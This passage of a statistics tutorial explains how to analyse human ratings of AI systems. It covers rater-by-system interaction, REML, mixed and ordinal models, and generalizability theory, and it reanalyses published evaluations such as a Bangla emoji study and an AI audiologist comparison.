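- **Systems.** Each system's average is 1 point from the overall average of 5.5, and each covers six ratings. The sum is 6 × (1² + 1²) = 12.
- **Raters.** The raters' averages are 0, −1.5 and 1.5 points from 5.5, and each covers four ratings. The sum is 4 × (0² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 18.
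- **Interaction.** If every rater saw the same 2-point gap, Rater 2 would average 5 for A and 3 for B, but the actual averages are 4.5 and 3.5. Rater 3 would average 8 and 6, but the actual averages are 8.5 and 5.5. Rater 1 fits exactly. Four cells are off by half a point, and each holds two ratings, so the sum is 2 × 4 × 0.5² = 2.
- **Residual.** In each of the six cells, both ratings are half a point from the cell's average. The sum is 12 × 0.5² = 3.

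Each *mean square* is a sum divided by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information it contains. The last column shows the average value each mean square would take over many such studies.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 12 | 1 | 12 | residual + 2 × interaction + a term for the true system gap |
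| Rater | 18 | 2 | 9 | residual + 2 × interaction + 4 × rater |
| Rater-by-system | 2 | 2 | 1 | residual + 2 × interaction |
| Residual | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | residual |

The multipliers are numbers of ratings. Each rater gave four ratings, so the rater variance is multiplied by four in the expected mean square for raters. Each rater gave each system two ratings, so the interaction variance is multiplied by two. The interaction variance also appears in the expected mean square for raters because a rater's average over only two systems still includes some of that rater's preferences for particular systems.

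Setting the observed mean squares equal to the expected ones gives the components:

- residual = 0.5
- rater-by-system = (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25
- rater = (9 − 1) / 4 = 2

The square root of the rater variance is 1.4, so raters typically differ from the average rater by about 1.4 points. The rater variance equals the covariance between the raters' average scores for A (6.5, 4.5, 8.5) and for B (4.5, 3.5, 5.5), which is 2. It therefore measures how much raters who score one system high also tend to score the other high.

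The estimated difference between the systems is 6.5 − 4.5 = 2. Each system's average rests on six ratings, and the interaction mean square measures the chance variation, so the standard error is √(1 × (1/6 + 1/6)) = 0.58. (Whether this is the right mean square depends on whether the raters stand for a wider population.)

Working directly from each rater's difference between the systems is simpler and gives the same answer. The differences are 2, 1 and 3, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the standard error of the average is 1/√3 = 0.58. With only three differences, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.5.

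### Unbalanced data

The hand calculation works because every rater scored each system equally often. When the counts differ, the sums of squares overlap and the answer depends on the order in which the analyst removes the effects. *Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) avoids this problem.

Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the values that would make the observed ratings most probable, assuming that each random term is normally distributed. It tends to underestimate variances because it measures spread around system averages estimated from the same ratings. In the three-rater example, it gives a rater variance of 1.33 instead of 2, an interaction variance of 0.08 instead of 0.25, and a standard error of the difference of 0.47 instead of 0.58. *Semiparametric Mixed Model for Evaluating Pathway-Environment Interaction* (2012) states that REML adjusts for this small-sample bias.

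REML first removes the systems' averages from the problem. It uses combinations of ratings whose expected value is zero whatever the systems' true averages are, such as Rater 1's score for an output from A minus Rater 2's score for another output from A. *A note on the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2014) defines these combinations using a matrix K that satisfies K′X = 0, where X records the fixed part of the model (here, which system each rating belongs to). Twelve ratings and two systems leave ten independent combinations. The software searches for the variances that make those ten most probable, and for the balanced example it finds the hand-calculated values of 2, 0.25 and 0.5.

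The estimated variances determine how much each comparison counts. Suppose one rater scores an output from each system, a second rater scores only A and a third scores only B. With the components above, the first rater's A-minus-B difference has a variance of 2 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 1.5. The difference between the other two raters' scores has a variance of 2 × (2 + 0.25 + 0.5) = 5.5, because it also includes the difference in their severity. Weighting each difference by the inverse of its variance gives the first rater's difference 79% of the weight, compared with 50% when each system's scores are simply averaged.

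The preferred method in *Randomization-based models for experiments* (2013) for designs that lack balance is to estimate the variances by REML and then the effects by weighted estimation. The paper notes that the REML search is iterative and can run into computational problems, and it suggests analysis-of-variance estimates as starting values.

*Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of generative AI in teams' creative decisions, used REML to fit a model to ratings of the teams' proposals. The estimated variances were 1.089 for raters, 0.208 for teams, 0.084 for proposals within teams and 0.629 for the residual. Raters accounted for 54% of the total variance. The main contrast between conditions was 0.39 points, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.67.

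### Random intercepts and random slopes

Regression software estimates the same quantities under different names. A model that combines fixed and random effects is a *mixed model*. *An Introduction to Mixed Models for Experimental Psychology* (Singmann and Kellen, 2019) describes its random terms as each person's displacement from the average. A *random intercept* moves all of a rater's scores up or down, so it represents severity. A *random slope* changes the size of an effect for that rater, so one for system represents rater-by-system interaction. In the example, Rater 3 scores 1.5 points above the average rater, and the gap between systems in Rater 3's scores is 1 point wider than average.

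Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4*, describe the usual software for the programming language R. Its function lmer uses REML by default and takes a table with one row per rating. The three-rater model is

```
lmer(rating ~ system + (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:system))
```

The term before the parentheses is fixed. Each parenthesis adds a random term, with the grouping after the vertical bar, and a colon means a combination of two factors. For a study in which every rater scores every output once, the formula becomes

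```
lmer(rating ~ system + (1 | rater) + (1 | item)
     + (1 | rater:system) + (1 | item:system)
     + (1 | rater:item))
```

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, write the random part of their model as (system | participant) + (system | item). The model gives each rater an intercept and system slopes and estimates the correlations between them, which can show, for instance, whether lenient raters see wider gaps between systems. It leaves out the three-way interaction of system, rater and item, which the residual absorbs.

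The size of a slope variance depends on how the analyst codes the systems. In the example, the interaction component is 0.25. Each rater's true gap between A and B contains one interaction effect for each system, so the estimated variance of the gaps is twice as large, 0.5. Judd and colleagues code two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes the slope half the gap and its variance 0.125. All three numbers measure the same disagreement among raters. Judd and colleagues warn that coding the conditions as 1 and 0 also changes the intercept variance, which then describes only the condition coded 0.

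Many evaluations include only random intercepts. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) modeled experts' scores of AI counselors with intercepts for evaluators and transcripts but no slopes for the counselor condition. Such a model treats differences in raters' preferences as residual noise. In the three-rater data, pooling the interaction and residual sums of squares gives a mean square of (2 + 3) / (2 + 6) = 0.625, which lowers the standard error from 0.58 to 0.46.

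That choice can lead to a retraction. Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, describe a 2015 article by Fisher and colleagues that linked makeup preferences to hormone levels. Fisher and colleagues retracted the article solely because they had used random intercepts where the data required a more complex structure, an error that seriously changed the significance of the main result.

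Adding every possible term is also risky. With eight systems, (system | rater) requires estimating eight variances and 28 correlations, too many for a panel of three raters like the one in the emoji study. The pair (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:system) requires only two variances for any number of systems, but it assumes that raters vary equally on every system. In simulations, Frossard and Renaud found that both overly simple and overly complex structures gave unreliable tests. Their extension of repeated-measures analysis of variance, which uses a separate variance for each interaction but no correlations, was the most reliable across a broad range of settings.

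### Variances from three to five raters

Rater variance describes a population of people, so a study with only a few raters estimates it imprecisely, even with thousands of ratings. The table shows 95% confidence intervals around an estimated rater variance of 2. They assume that severities are normally distributed and that each rater has given enough ratings for the analyst to know their severity exactly.

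| Raters | 95% interval for the rater variance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 79 |
| 4 | 0.6 to 28 |
| 5 | 0.7 to 17 |
| 30 | 1.3 to 3.6 |

More items cannot narrow these intervals. *Too Late to Prune* used four raters, so even under these ideal assumptions the interval for its rater variance, estimated at 1.089, would run from about 0.35 to 15. The evidence for its main contrast was stronger. The effect remained positive, and its 95% interval excluded zero, whichever rater the researchers left out.

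An interval may also describe the wrong uncertainty. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* attributed 47.1% of the variation within complaints to differences between its two sets of rewrites. It calculated its intervals by resampling the complaints, which shows how the result might change with other complaints but not with other rewriters. Similarly, resampling items in a study with three raters doesn't show how the result might change with other raters.

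Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated plants on two to eight mountains. The mountains correspond to raters, and the effect of temperature corresponds to the difference between systems. With few mountains, many variance estimates were exactly zero and the rest had a long tail of high values. The estimates became reasonably stable from about five mountains, though slope variances were still biased at eight. REML produced fewer zeros than ordinary maximum likelihood. Small panels affect fixed-effect estimates less. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* cites earlier simulations in which these estimates were generally no more biased with three groups than with five.

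A variance estimate calculated from mean squares can be negative. Suppose Rater 2 had given B a 2 and a 3, and Rater 3 had given B a 6 and a 7. The gap between the systems would then be exactly 2 points for all three raters, the interaction mean square would be 0, and the estimated interaction variance would be (0 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.25. This can happen even though a true variance is never negative, because the estimate is calculated by subtracting one noisy mean square from another. REML software usually prevents it by not letting variance estimates go below zero.

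A zero estimate of the interaction variance is weak evidence that raters agree. If the true interaction variance were 0.25 and the residual variance 0.5, 37% of studies with three raters and two ratings per cell would still produce an interaction estimate of zero or below, compared with 58% if the true interaction variance were zero. *Degrees-of-Freedom Approximations for Conditional-Mean Inference in Random-Lot Stability Analysis* (2026) reports a similar figure in a different setting, where 52% to 57% of datasets simulated with no slope variance gave an estimate of zero.

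A strongly negative estimate can instead show that the model is wrong. If each rater must divide ten points between A and B, a high score for one forces a low score for the other. Every rater averages 5, so the mean square for raters is zero, and the estimated rater variance is negative whenever raters divide the points differently. Scores from the same rater are then less alike than scores from different raters, which a sum of independent random effects cannot represent. *Randomization-based models for experiments* explains that software which permits negative components is in effect fitting a broader model, where individual components may be negative as long as together they imply possible variances and covariances for the ratings.

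Variance estimates of zero also affect the test of the system difference. A fit is *singular* if it estimates a variance as zero or a correlation as 1 or −1. Fitting (system | rater) to the three-rater data gives a singular fit because the raters' gaps increase exactly linearly with their leniency. When Oberpriller and colleagues simulated data with varying slopes, singular fits gave false positives about 10% of the time, against a target of 5%, while other fits gave them 1% to 3% of the time. They recommend starting with correlated intercepts and slopes, dropping the correlation if the fit is singular, and treating the groups as fixed effects if it is still singular.

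### Ratings as ordered categories

All these calculations treat ratings as numbers, so moving from 2 to 3 counts as much as moving from 4 to 5. But a rater may give 4s freely and save 5s for exceptional outputs. *Ordinal* models use only the order of the categories.

The most common kind assumes that a rater has a continuous impression of quality and that *thresholds* divide it into categories. A five-point scale has four thresholds. In the cumulative logit model with rater and item effects, each threshold k has the equation

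log( P(rating ≤ k) / P(rating > k) ) = threshold k − (system effect + rater effect + item effect)

The rater and item effects are random intercepts, and analysts can add interactions as before. Higher quality or a more lenient rater lowers the probability of a score of k or less. Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, system B has an effect of 0, and system A has an effect of 1. On an average item, a rater with an effect of 0 has a 27% chance of giving B a 4 or 5 and a 50% chance of giving A a 4 or 5.

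The variance components are now on the underlying scale, where the logit model fixes the residual variance at 3.29, so analysts can't compare them directly with variances in squared rating points. The related many-facet Rasch model compares each category with the next one up. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) used it to estimate severity separately for human and AI raters of summaries.

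An ordinal model can remove a rater-by-system interaction caused only by the scale's upper limit. With the thresholds above, the rater with an effect of 0 gives B an average of 3.00 and A an average of 3.48. A lenient rater with an effect of 3 gives B 4.36 and A 4.68. Both raters perceive the same difference in quality, but the measured gap shrinks from 0.48 to 0.32 because the lenient rater's scores for B are already near the top of the scale. In an analysis of the raw scores, the smaller gap would appear as an interaction.

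Howcroft and Rieser argue for ordinal models because they have more statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference. They simulated comparisons of two systems with 50, 100 or 500 items per system and three or ten ratings per text, using variances based on six sets of ratings of generated text. The ordinal model was more likely than the linear model to detect the difference in every setting, especially when the difference was small and the ratings were noisy. With 50 items per system, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100.

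Those simulations favored the ordinal model because the ratings were generated from an ordinal model. The linear analysis also adjusted its p-values for limited degrees of freedom, which the standard test in the ordinal software does not do. Some of the ordinal model's extra power may therefore have come from a more lenient test.

Comparisons on real data often show little difference between the two kinds of model. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) used ordinal models to repeat its analysis of how source labels affect people's judgments of arguments, and its main conclusions did not change. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) also ran both kinds of model on seven-point ratings of captions. Similar results were expected because the ratings were not very skewed and few were at the ends of the scale.

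*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) presents a case where the results did differ. An earlier study of four ways to learn a puzzle in virtual reality had used analysis of variance and found no significant differences on any of nine workload questions. Using ordinal models, Syiem and Velloso found that learners who watched an avatar of themselves reported less physical demand (p = 0.019) and more stress (p = 0.037) than those who practiced actively. The reversal is fragile because comparing three conditions with a fourth on nine questions makes 27 tests, of which one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance. For physical demand, the confidence intervals from the two methods also differed only slightly.

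The choice between treating ratings as numbers and treating them as ordered categories matters most when systems differ in how widely their scores spread. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) showed that treating ordinal data as numbers can produce false alarms, missed effects and even reversed orderings. A reversal needs careful interpretation, though. Suppose the thresholds are −3, −2, −1 and 0, system A's underlying quality has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and B's has an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A has the higher average quality, but its ratings average 4.23 and B's average 4.72. B is also more likely than A to reach any given score or better. A's higher average quality comes from outputs far above the top threshold, which all receive a 5, so its advantage depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

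The standard cumulative model assumes equal spreads and describes the difference between two systems as a single shift. In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) show where this fails, using a hypothetical survey of how often people feel sad. In one group, 40% answer "never" and 30% "always", compared with 5% and 20% in the other. The second group has the higher average, but the first has more people at both extremes. Two AI systems could differ in the same way if one is sometimes excellent and sometimes useless while the other is reliably decent. Neither an average nor a single shift describes that difference, so Schnuerch and colleagues recommend first checking whether one group is at least as likely as the other to score at or above every point on the scale.

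An ordinal model does not help if the analyst has already treated the ratings as numbers. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) subtracted people's ratings of human responses from their ratings of AI responses, then fitted a cumulative logit model to the differences, which ran from −4 to 4. Subtracting the ratings assumes that a move from 1 to 2 equals a move from 4 to 5, which is the assumption an ordinal model is meant to avoid. Modeling the original ratings, with a system effect and a random intercept for each rater, would keep the comparison within raters without that assumption.

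## Whether raters count as a sample of a wider population

In the three-rater example, system A scored two points higher than system B on average. To test whether chance could explain that lead, an analyst divides the mean square for systems, which was 12, by an *error term*, the mean square that measures chance variation. The result, an *F ratio*, tends to be near 1 if the systems don't really differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a ratio at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. Two mean squares could serve as the error term, and they lead to different conclusions at the usual cutoff of 0.05.

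| Error term | Mean square | F ratio | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.5 | 24 | 1 and 6 | 0.003 |
| Rater-by-system interaction | 1 | 12 | 1 and 2 | 0.07 |

The argument for using the interaction has three premises:

1. The conclusion is about how people of a certain kind would judge the systems, and the raters are examples of such people.
2. People of that kind differ in how much better they find one system than another.
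3. A rater brings the same preferences to item after item.

If these hold, 100 ratings from someone who likes long answers measure that person's taste precisely, but that person is still a single example from a population whose tastes vary. The rater is therefore the *unit of replication*, the thing a study must repeat to learn about the population. The example has three raters, and the rater-by-system mean square measures how much the gap between the systems varies among them.

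The expected mean squares lead to the same choice. Suppose people in general had no preference between A and B, but individuals varied as much as the example's estimates suggest. Three raters' preferences would rarely cancel exactly, so the system mean square would average 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1. This is the same as the expected interaction mean square and twice the residual mean square. A test against the residual would therefore give a significant difference in 13% of studies instead of 5%. With 100 ratings per rater and system instead of two, that share would rise to 78%.

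Cornfield and Tukey (1956), in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, derived the expected values of the mean squares for designs with several factors. A guide by UCLA OARC (2007), a university computing office, adapts their method for choosing error terms. According to the guide, textbooks and software differ on whether a rater's interaction effects must sum to zero across the systems. This choice affects the test for differences between raters but not the error term for systems.

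Simulations show the same danger in evaluations judged by AI models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that 95% confidence intervals which ignored the choice of judge and prompt contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the variation they left out stayed the same size. With human ratings, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that p-values rose when the analysis kept track of each rater across items. For one metric on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, the best number of raters increased from 40 to 100.

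### When items are a sample too

If the items also stand for a wider population, and every rater scores every system on every item, the error term must cover item-by-system variation as well:

combined error term = rater-by-system mean square + item-by-system mean square − residual mean square

The rater-by-system and item-by-system mean squares each include the residual variance, so the subtraction avoids counting it twice. In variance components, the formula of Judd and colleagues becomes

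variance of a difference = 2 × (rater-by-system / raters + item-by-system / items + residual / (raters × items))

The residual here includes the three-way interaction. Adding items shrinks the last two terms but leaves the rater-by-system term unchanged.

A combined error term has no exact degrees of freedom, so Judd and colleagues estimate them with the Satterthwaite approximation. An older method from language research calculates one F ratio with people as the sample (F1) and another with items as the sample (F2). It then combines them as min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2), so ratios of 6 and 12 give 4. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that using F1 or F2 alone could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. The combined tests were very conservative when either people or items varied little.

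If each rater scores items that no other rater scores, as in the three-rater example, the rater-by-system mean square already includes the variation between items, so it can serve as the error term by itself.

### The emoji study

The Bangla emoji study, in which three raters scored eight systems on the same 290 sentences, shows how much the choice of error term can matter. Sadab and Sakhawat report a mean square of 11.85 for systems, 20.25 for the rater-by-system interaction and 0.64 for the residual. The F statistic for systems is 18.62 (p < 10⁻¹⁶) when tested against the residual, but 0.59 (p = 0.76) when tested against the interaction. The systems' averages were closer together than the raters' disagreements alone would suggest.

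Sadab and Sakhawat equate the residual test with the common practice of averaging the raters' scores and running a paired test over items. Strictly, that practice uses the item-by-system mean square, which the paper does not list. The paper's variance shares imply a value of about 0.9, which gives an F of about 13, still very strong evidence of a difference. If raters and items are both treated as samples, the combined error term is about 20.5 and F is 0.58. This is almost the same result as treating only the raters as a sample.

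Comparisons between pairs of systems show the same split. Of the 28 pairs, 19 differed significantly in paired tests over sentences, and 13 still did after correction for multiple comparisons. No pair differed significantly when the rater was the unit of replication. All three raters favored the same system in only five pairs, fewer than the seven expected if each rater had chosen at random.

These results don't show that the systems are equally good. The top system, Gemma-3-27B, scored 0.34 points higher than the bottom one, Grok-4-Fast. The interaction mean square gives a 95% interval of −0.12 to 0.80 for this gap, so the true difference could be zero or more than twice the observed one. If only the sentences count as a sample, the interval is 0.25 to 0.43.

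The ranking also depended on which raters were on the panel. Leaving out one rater moved Claude-3-Haiku from third to first, and leaving out another put it last and Mistral-Large first. Gemma-3-27B stayed first when the third was left out. According to the abstract, removing any rater changes the winner, but the paper's table shows a change in only two of the three cases.

The ranking closely followed output length. The average number of emojis a system used accounted for 78.7% of the variance between the systems' average scores. Each extra emoji added an estimated 0.159 points, so the gap between the best and worst systems was about the same as the estimated effect of two extra emojis.

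To remove the effect of length, Sadab and Sakhawat compared any two systems only on sentences where both had used the same number of emojis. In these 2,599 comparisons, Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth to first and Grok-4-Fast from last to fourth. The new order was nearly unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.12, although Sadab and Sakhawat call the change a reversal in their abstract. The matching also changes which sentences are compared. If one system usually gives two or three emojis and another usually gives more, they match only on sentences where at least one of them gives a different number than usual.

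The effect of length differed widely among the three raters. An extra emoji raised one rater's scores by 0.329 points and another's by 0.085, and lowered the third's by 0.024. The paper's p-value for the length effect, about 10⁻²⁵, uses individual ratings as the unit of analysis, a practice the paper criticizes in tests of the systems. With one slope per rater, the average slope is 0.13 and p is about 0.34. Length explains much of this panel's ranking, but three raters are too few to establish that Bangla speakers in general prefer more emojis.

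### Generalizability and the decision study

*Generalizability theory* uses the variance components to measure reliability and plan the next study. It comes from educational testing, where examiners and exam questions both affect a student's mark. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, describe its two stages. A *generalizability study* estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. A *decision study* uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, such as one with more examiners.

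The theory's target is the *universe score*, the average score a student would receive over every version of the test that the examiner would accept as equivalent. In an AI evaluation, the universe score is a system's average over all the raters and items that the conclusion is meant to cover. Reliability therefore depends on which universe is specified, as *Beyond classical metrics* emphasizes. For example, ratings from three people can be a very reliable measure of those people's opinions but an unreliable estimate of what other raters would think.

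For a fully crossed study, the *generalizability coefficient* is

G = system variance / (system variance + rater-by-system / raters + item-by-system / items + residual / (raters × items))

The generalizability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the correlation you would expect between the systems' averages in two independent studies of the same size. It leaves out rater severity because severity affects all the systems equally. When the score itself matters, as with a pass mark, Tavakol and Brennan recommend a related coefficient, Phi, which includes severity.

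The emoji study shows why reliability levels off as items are added. The rater-by-system variance component is (20.25 − 0.64) / 290 = 0.068. The other components come from the residual mean square and the paper's variance shares.

| Component | Variance | Divided by | Contribution to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater-by-system | 0.068 | 3 raters | 0.0225 |
| Item-by-system | 0.09 | 290 sentences | 0.0003 |
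| Residual | 0.64 | 870 ratings per system | 0.0007 |

The rater-by-system interaction accounts for about 3.5% of the variance in individual ratings but about 96% of the error in a system's average. Using infinitely many sentences would reduce the total error only from 0.0235 to 0.0225, while doubling the number of raters would halve the interaction's contribution.

### Checking the projection of 27 raters

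Sadab and Sakhawat report a generalizability coefficient of 0.336 for their study. They project that a panel judging the same number of sentences would need 27 raters to reach 0.8, a conventional threshold, and 70 to reach 0.9. These figures depend on the system variance, and the usual estimate of it is negative:

system variance = (11.85 − 20.25) / 870 = −0.0097

The full formula also subtracts a small allowance for the item-by-system interaction, which makes the estimate slightly more negative.

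The published figures come back if one uses the variance of the eight observed averages instead. Dividing their summed squared deviations by eight gives 0.0119, and then

G = 0.0119 / (0.0119 + 0.0225 + 0.0003 + 0.0007) = 0.336

With the same 0.0119 in the numerator, the coefficient first passes 0.8 at 27 raters. But observed averages differ partly because of error, so their variance does not estimate the true differences between systems. Even if all eight systems were equally good, the interaction mean square implies that their averages would have a variance of about 20.25 / 870 = 0.023. The observed variance, divided by seven to be comparable, was only 0.014.

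A quicker check is that G equals 1 − 1/F under the usual estimate of system variance, where F is the F ratio computed with the correct error term. For the three-rater example, this gives 1 − 1/12 = 0.92. Any F below 1 gives a negative coefficient, so an F of 0.59 and a coefficient of 0.336 can't both come from the standard calculation.

Setting the negative variance to zero makes G zero, and then no panel would be large enough. But if the effects are normally distributed, the two mean squares are compatible with any G up to about 0.63 for the current design. At 0.63, eight raters would be enough to reach 0.8. The data therefore can't show whether the study needs eight raters, 27, or more than anyone could recruit.

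Sadab and Sakhawat's broader advice still holds despite this error. They recommend a small crossed pilot study to estimate rater disagreement before collecting thousands of ratings. They also argue that more sentences cannot compensate for a panel of only three raters, which follows from the formula whatever the system variance is. But a pilot with three raters gives only a rough estimate of disagreement, so any panel size based on that estimate needs a wide uncertainty range.

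### Objections to treating raters as a sample

Evaluators recruit raters from whoever is available rather than sampling them at random. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* states the usual assumption that raters are a random sample from an infinite universe of interchangeable raters. The emoji study's three raters, all university-educated speakers of similar age, were not such a sample.

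Unrepresentative recruitment is a good reason to narrow the population, perhaps to educated young Bangla speakers who would volunteer for such a task, but not to treat the panel's preferences as if everyone in that population shared them. Testing against the residual does not correct for the recruitment, and it leaves out the disagreement the study did observe. A narrow panel may well understate how much people disagree, in which case even the interaction test is too optimistic. Sadab and Sakhawat suggest that a broader panel might instead disagree less, and three raters are too few to rule this out.

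Experts are a harder case because their judgment may be the standard. If a publisher's three editors will decide which system the publisher uses, only their opinions matter, not those of a wider population. The same reasoning applies to automated judges. Messing treats judge models as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately, and reports that intervals that allow for new judges are too wide when the panel is the target, containing the true value 99% to 100% of the time instead of the intended 95%. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) scored student essays with two human examiners and seven AI models. They treated the raters as random because they wanted conclusions that would hold for other raters.

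Expert raters can still be a sample of a wider population. If another qualified editor could have taken one of the three places, and the publisher would have trusted that panel just as much, the editors are a sample of qualified editors. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), US guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in scans, takes this view of radiologists. It recommends choosing readers who represent the intended users and using confidence intervals that account for variation between readers as well as between cases.

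Perhaps the most practical objection is that the interaction test has very little power with three raters. Suppose the difference between each rater's average ratings of systems A and B is normally distributed across the population, and 84% of people favor A. Even with unlimited items, a three-rater study would find a significant difference only 18% of the time. If 98% of people favored A, the figure would rise to just 47%. Agreement among all three raters is weak evidence by itself, since three raters choosing at random would all pick the same system one time in four.

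Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, give the example of a radiology study planned to detect a difference of 0.05 in diagnostic accuracy between two ways of presenting heart and chest scans, where an accuracy of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For 80% power, the study would need 170 cases with six readers and 213 with five. With three readers it would need more than 2,000, the most the calculation allowed. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. If a study has fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and the study as a first step.

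That advice is sound only if researchers also limit their conclusion to the panel. Low power means the data contain little information about other raters, and replacing the error term does not add any. It only makes the estimate for the panel more precise. Researchers may be tempted to run the fixed-panel test because it is significant and then write that people in general prefer system A.

### What a fixed panel can support

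Statisticians do not agree on what "fixed" and "random" mean. The paper *Analysis of variance* lists five definitions, and the same factor can be fixed under one and random under another. The estimated gap between systems is the same whether the analyst treats raters as fixed or random, but the uncertainty around it depends on whether the claim covers only the panel or a wider population of raters.

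In the three-rater example, a fixed-panel analysis gives a 95% interval of 1.0 to 3.0 points for the raters' average gap between A and B. This supports the claim that these three raters, on average, score A higher than B and would probably do so again on new items of the same kind. It doesn't support the claim that other people would agree. The interval that treats the raters as a sample of a wider population is −0.5 to 4.5 points, which includes zero.

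A fixed-panel result also doesn't establish that every rater prefers the winner. In the emoji study, 19 pairs of systems differed significantly on the panel's average, but the raters were unanimous on only five pairs in total. The average can reflect one rater with strong preferences and two with weak ones, so a report of a fixed-panel comparison needs to include the difference between each rater's scores for the two systems as well as the average.

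A small panel can still refute a sweeping claim. If one rater consistently scores B higher than A over hundreds of items, then not everyone prefers A, whether or not the raters are a sample of a wider population. The result doesn't show how common that rater's preference is.

Researchers can also report the analysis both ways, with raters as fixed and as random, so readers can see which findings depend on the particular raters used. *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* had five observers compare the quality of scans. It treated them as fixed because there were so few, then repeated the analysis with observers as random. The intervals widened, and most of the low-dose results held, but at full dose one of the new method's settings lost its significant advantage on two questions.

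Hillis and Schartz ask authors to state whether their conclusions apply to a population of readers, a population of cases or both, and to explain why. They say published studies too often leave this out. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent statement would name the kinds of people and prompts the ranking is meant to cover.

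## When raters disagree about which system is better

In the three-rater example, all three raters preferred A, but by different amounts. Those differences count as rater-by-system interaction, and so would one rater's preference for B. Raters can disagree in three ways that produce the same amount of interaction but mean different things for the claim that A is better.

Some raters simply use more of the scale. These are two raters' average scores for three systems on a ten-point scale:

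| Scale use | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Every gap between Rater 1's scores is three times as wide as the matching gap between Rater 2's. Stretching Rater 2's scores by that factor around their average reproduces Rater 1's exactly, so the two raters may hold the same view of the systems.

Raters can also agree on the order but not on the size of particular gaps:

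| Gap size | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Both raters rank system A first and system C last. Rater 1 scores B close to A, while Rater 2 scores it close to C, so no linear rescaling turns one rater's scores into the other's.

Finally, raters can prefer different systems:

| Preference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

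The interaction sum of squares for these averages is 4 in all three tables. The two raters in each table are equally severe, since they have the same overall average. Yet someone choosing between A and B could safely pick A in the first two tables, while in the third the choice depends on which rater's opinion matters.

When a study compares only two systems, a rater who uses more of the scale looks the same as one who sees a bigger difference between the systems. If one rater scores the systems 1 point apart and another scores them 3 points apart, either could explain the second rater's larger gap.

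### Four raters who agreed on the winner

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where raters disagreed only about the size of the gap between the AI and the human audiologists. An AI system and 17 practicing audiologists consulted with the same simulated patients, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English. Four other audiologists, who did not know which transcripts came from the AI, scored them on a 21-item rubric, with two raters per consultation. The same rater almost always scored both the AI's and the human's consultation for a case, so the rater's severity canceled out of the comparison.

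On a five-point composite, the AI averaged 1.35 points higher. All four raters favored it, but their margins ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points. In the 115 pairs where one rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI scored higher in 107, tied in three and scored lower in five. When any one rater was left out, the AI still led by an average of 1.10 to 1.60 points.

Differences between the cases may explain part of that range. The rater with the 2.34-point gap scored only Chinese consultations, where the AI's lead was larger (1.75 points, against 0.91 in English). Without this rater, the lead in Chinese falls to about 1.3, still about a point smaller than the lead this rater saw. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the rater's severity or a native speaker's greater sensitivity to the language. Severity alone would not widen the gap, so wider use of the scale is a more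 plausible alternative to sensitivity. With only two competitors, the ratings cannot show which of those two explanations is right.

The published 95% interval for the lead, 1.15 to 1.54 points, does not account for how the lead might vary with different raters. Four raters choosing at random would all favor the same system one time in eight. The 107 pairs do show that these four raters hold their preference consistently.

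### What interaction does to each design

If every rater scores every system equally often, the difference between two systems' averages equals the average of each rater's difference between the two. In the preference table, A and B both average 6, which is correct for this panel because one rater prefers A by 2 points and the other prefers B by 2. In a complete design, rater-system interaction doesn't distort the panel's average, but it makes that average a less certain estimate of how other people would score the systems. This is why interaction serves as the error term when raters represent a wider population.

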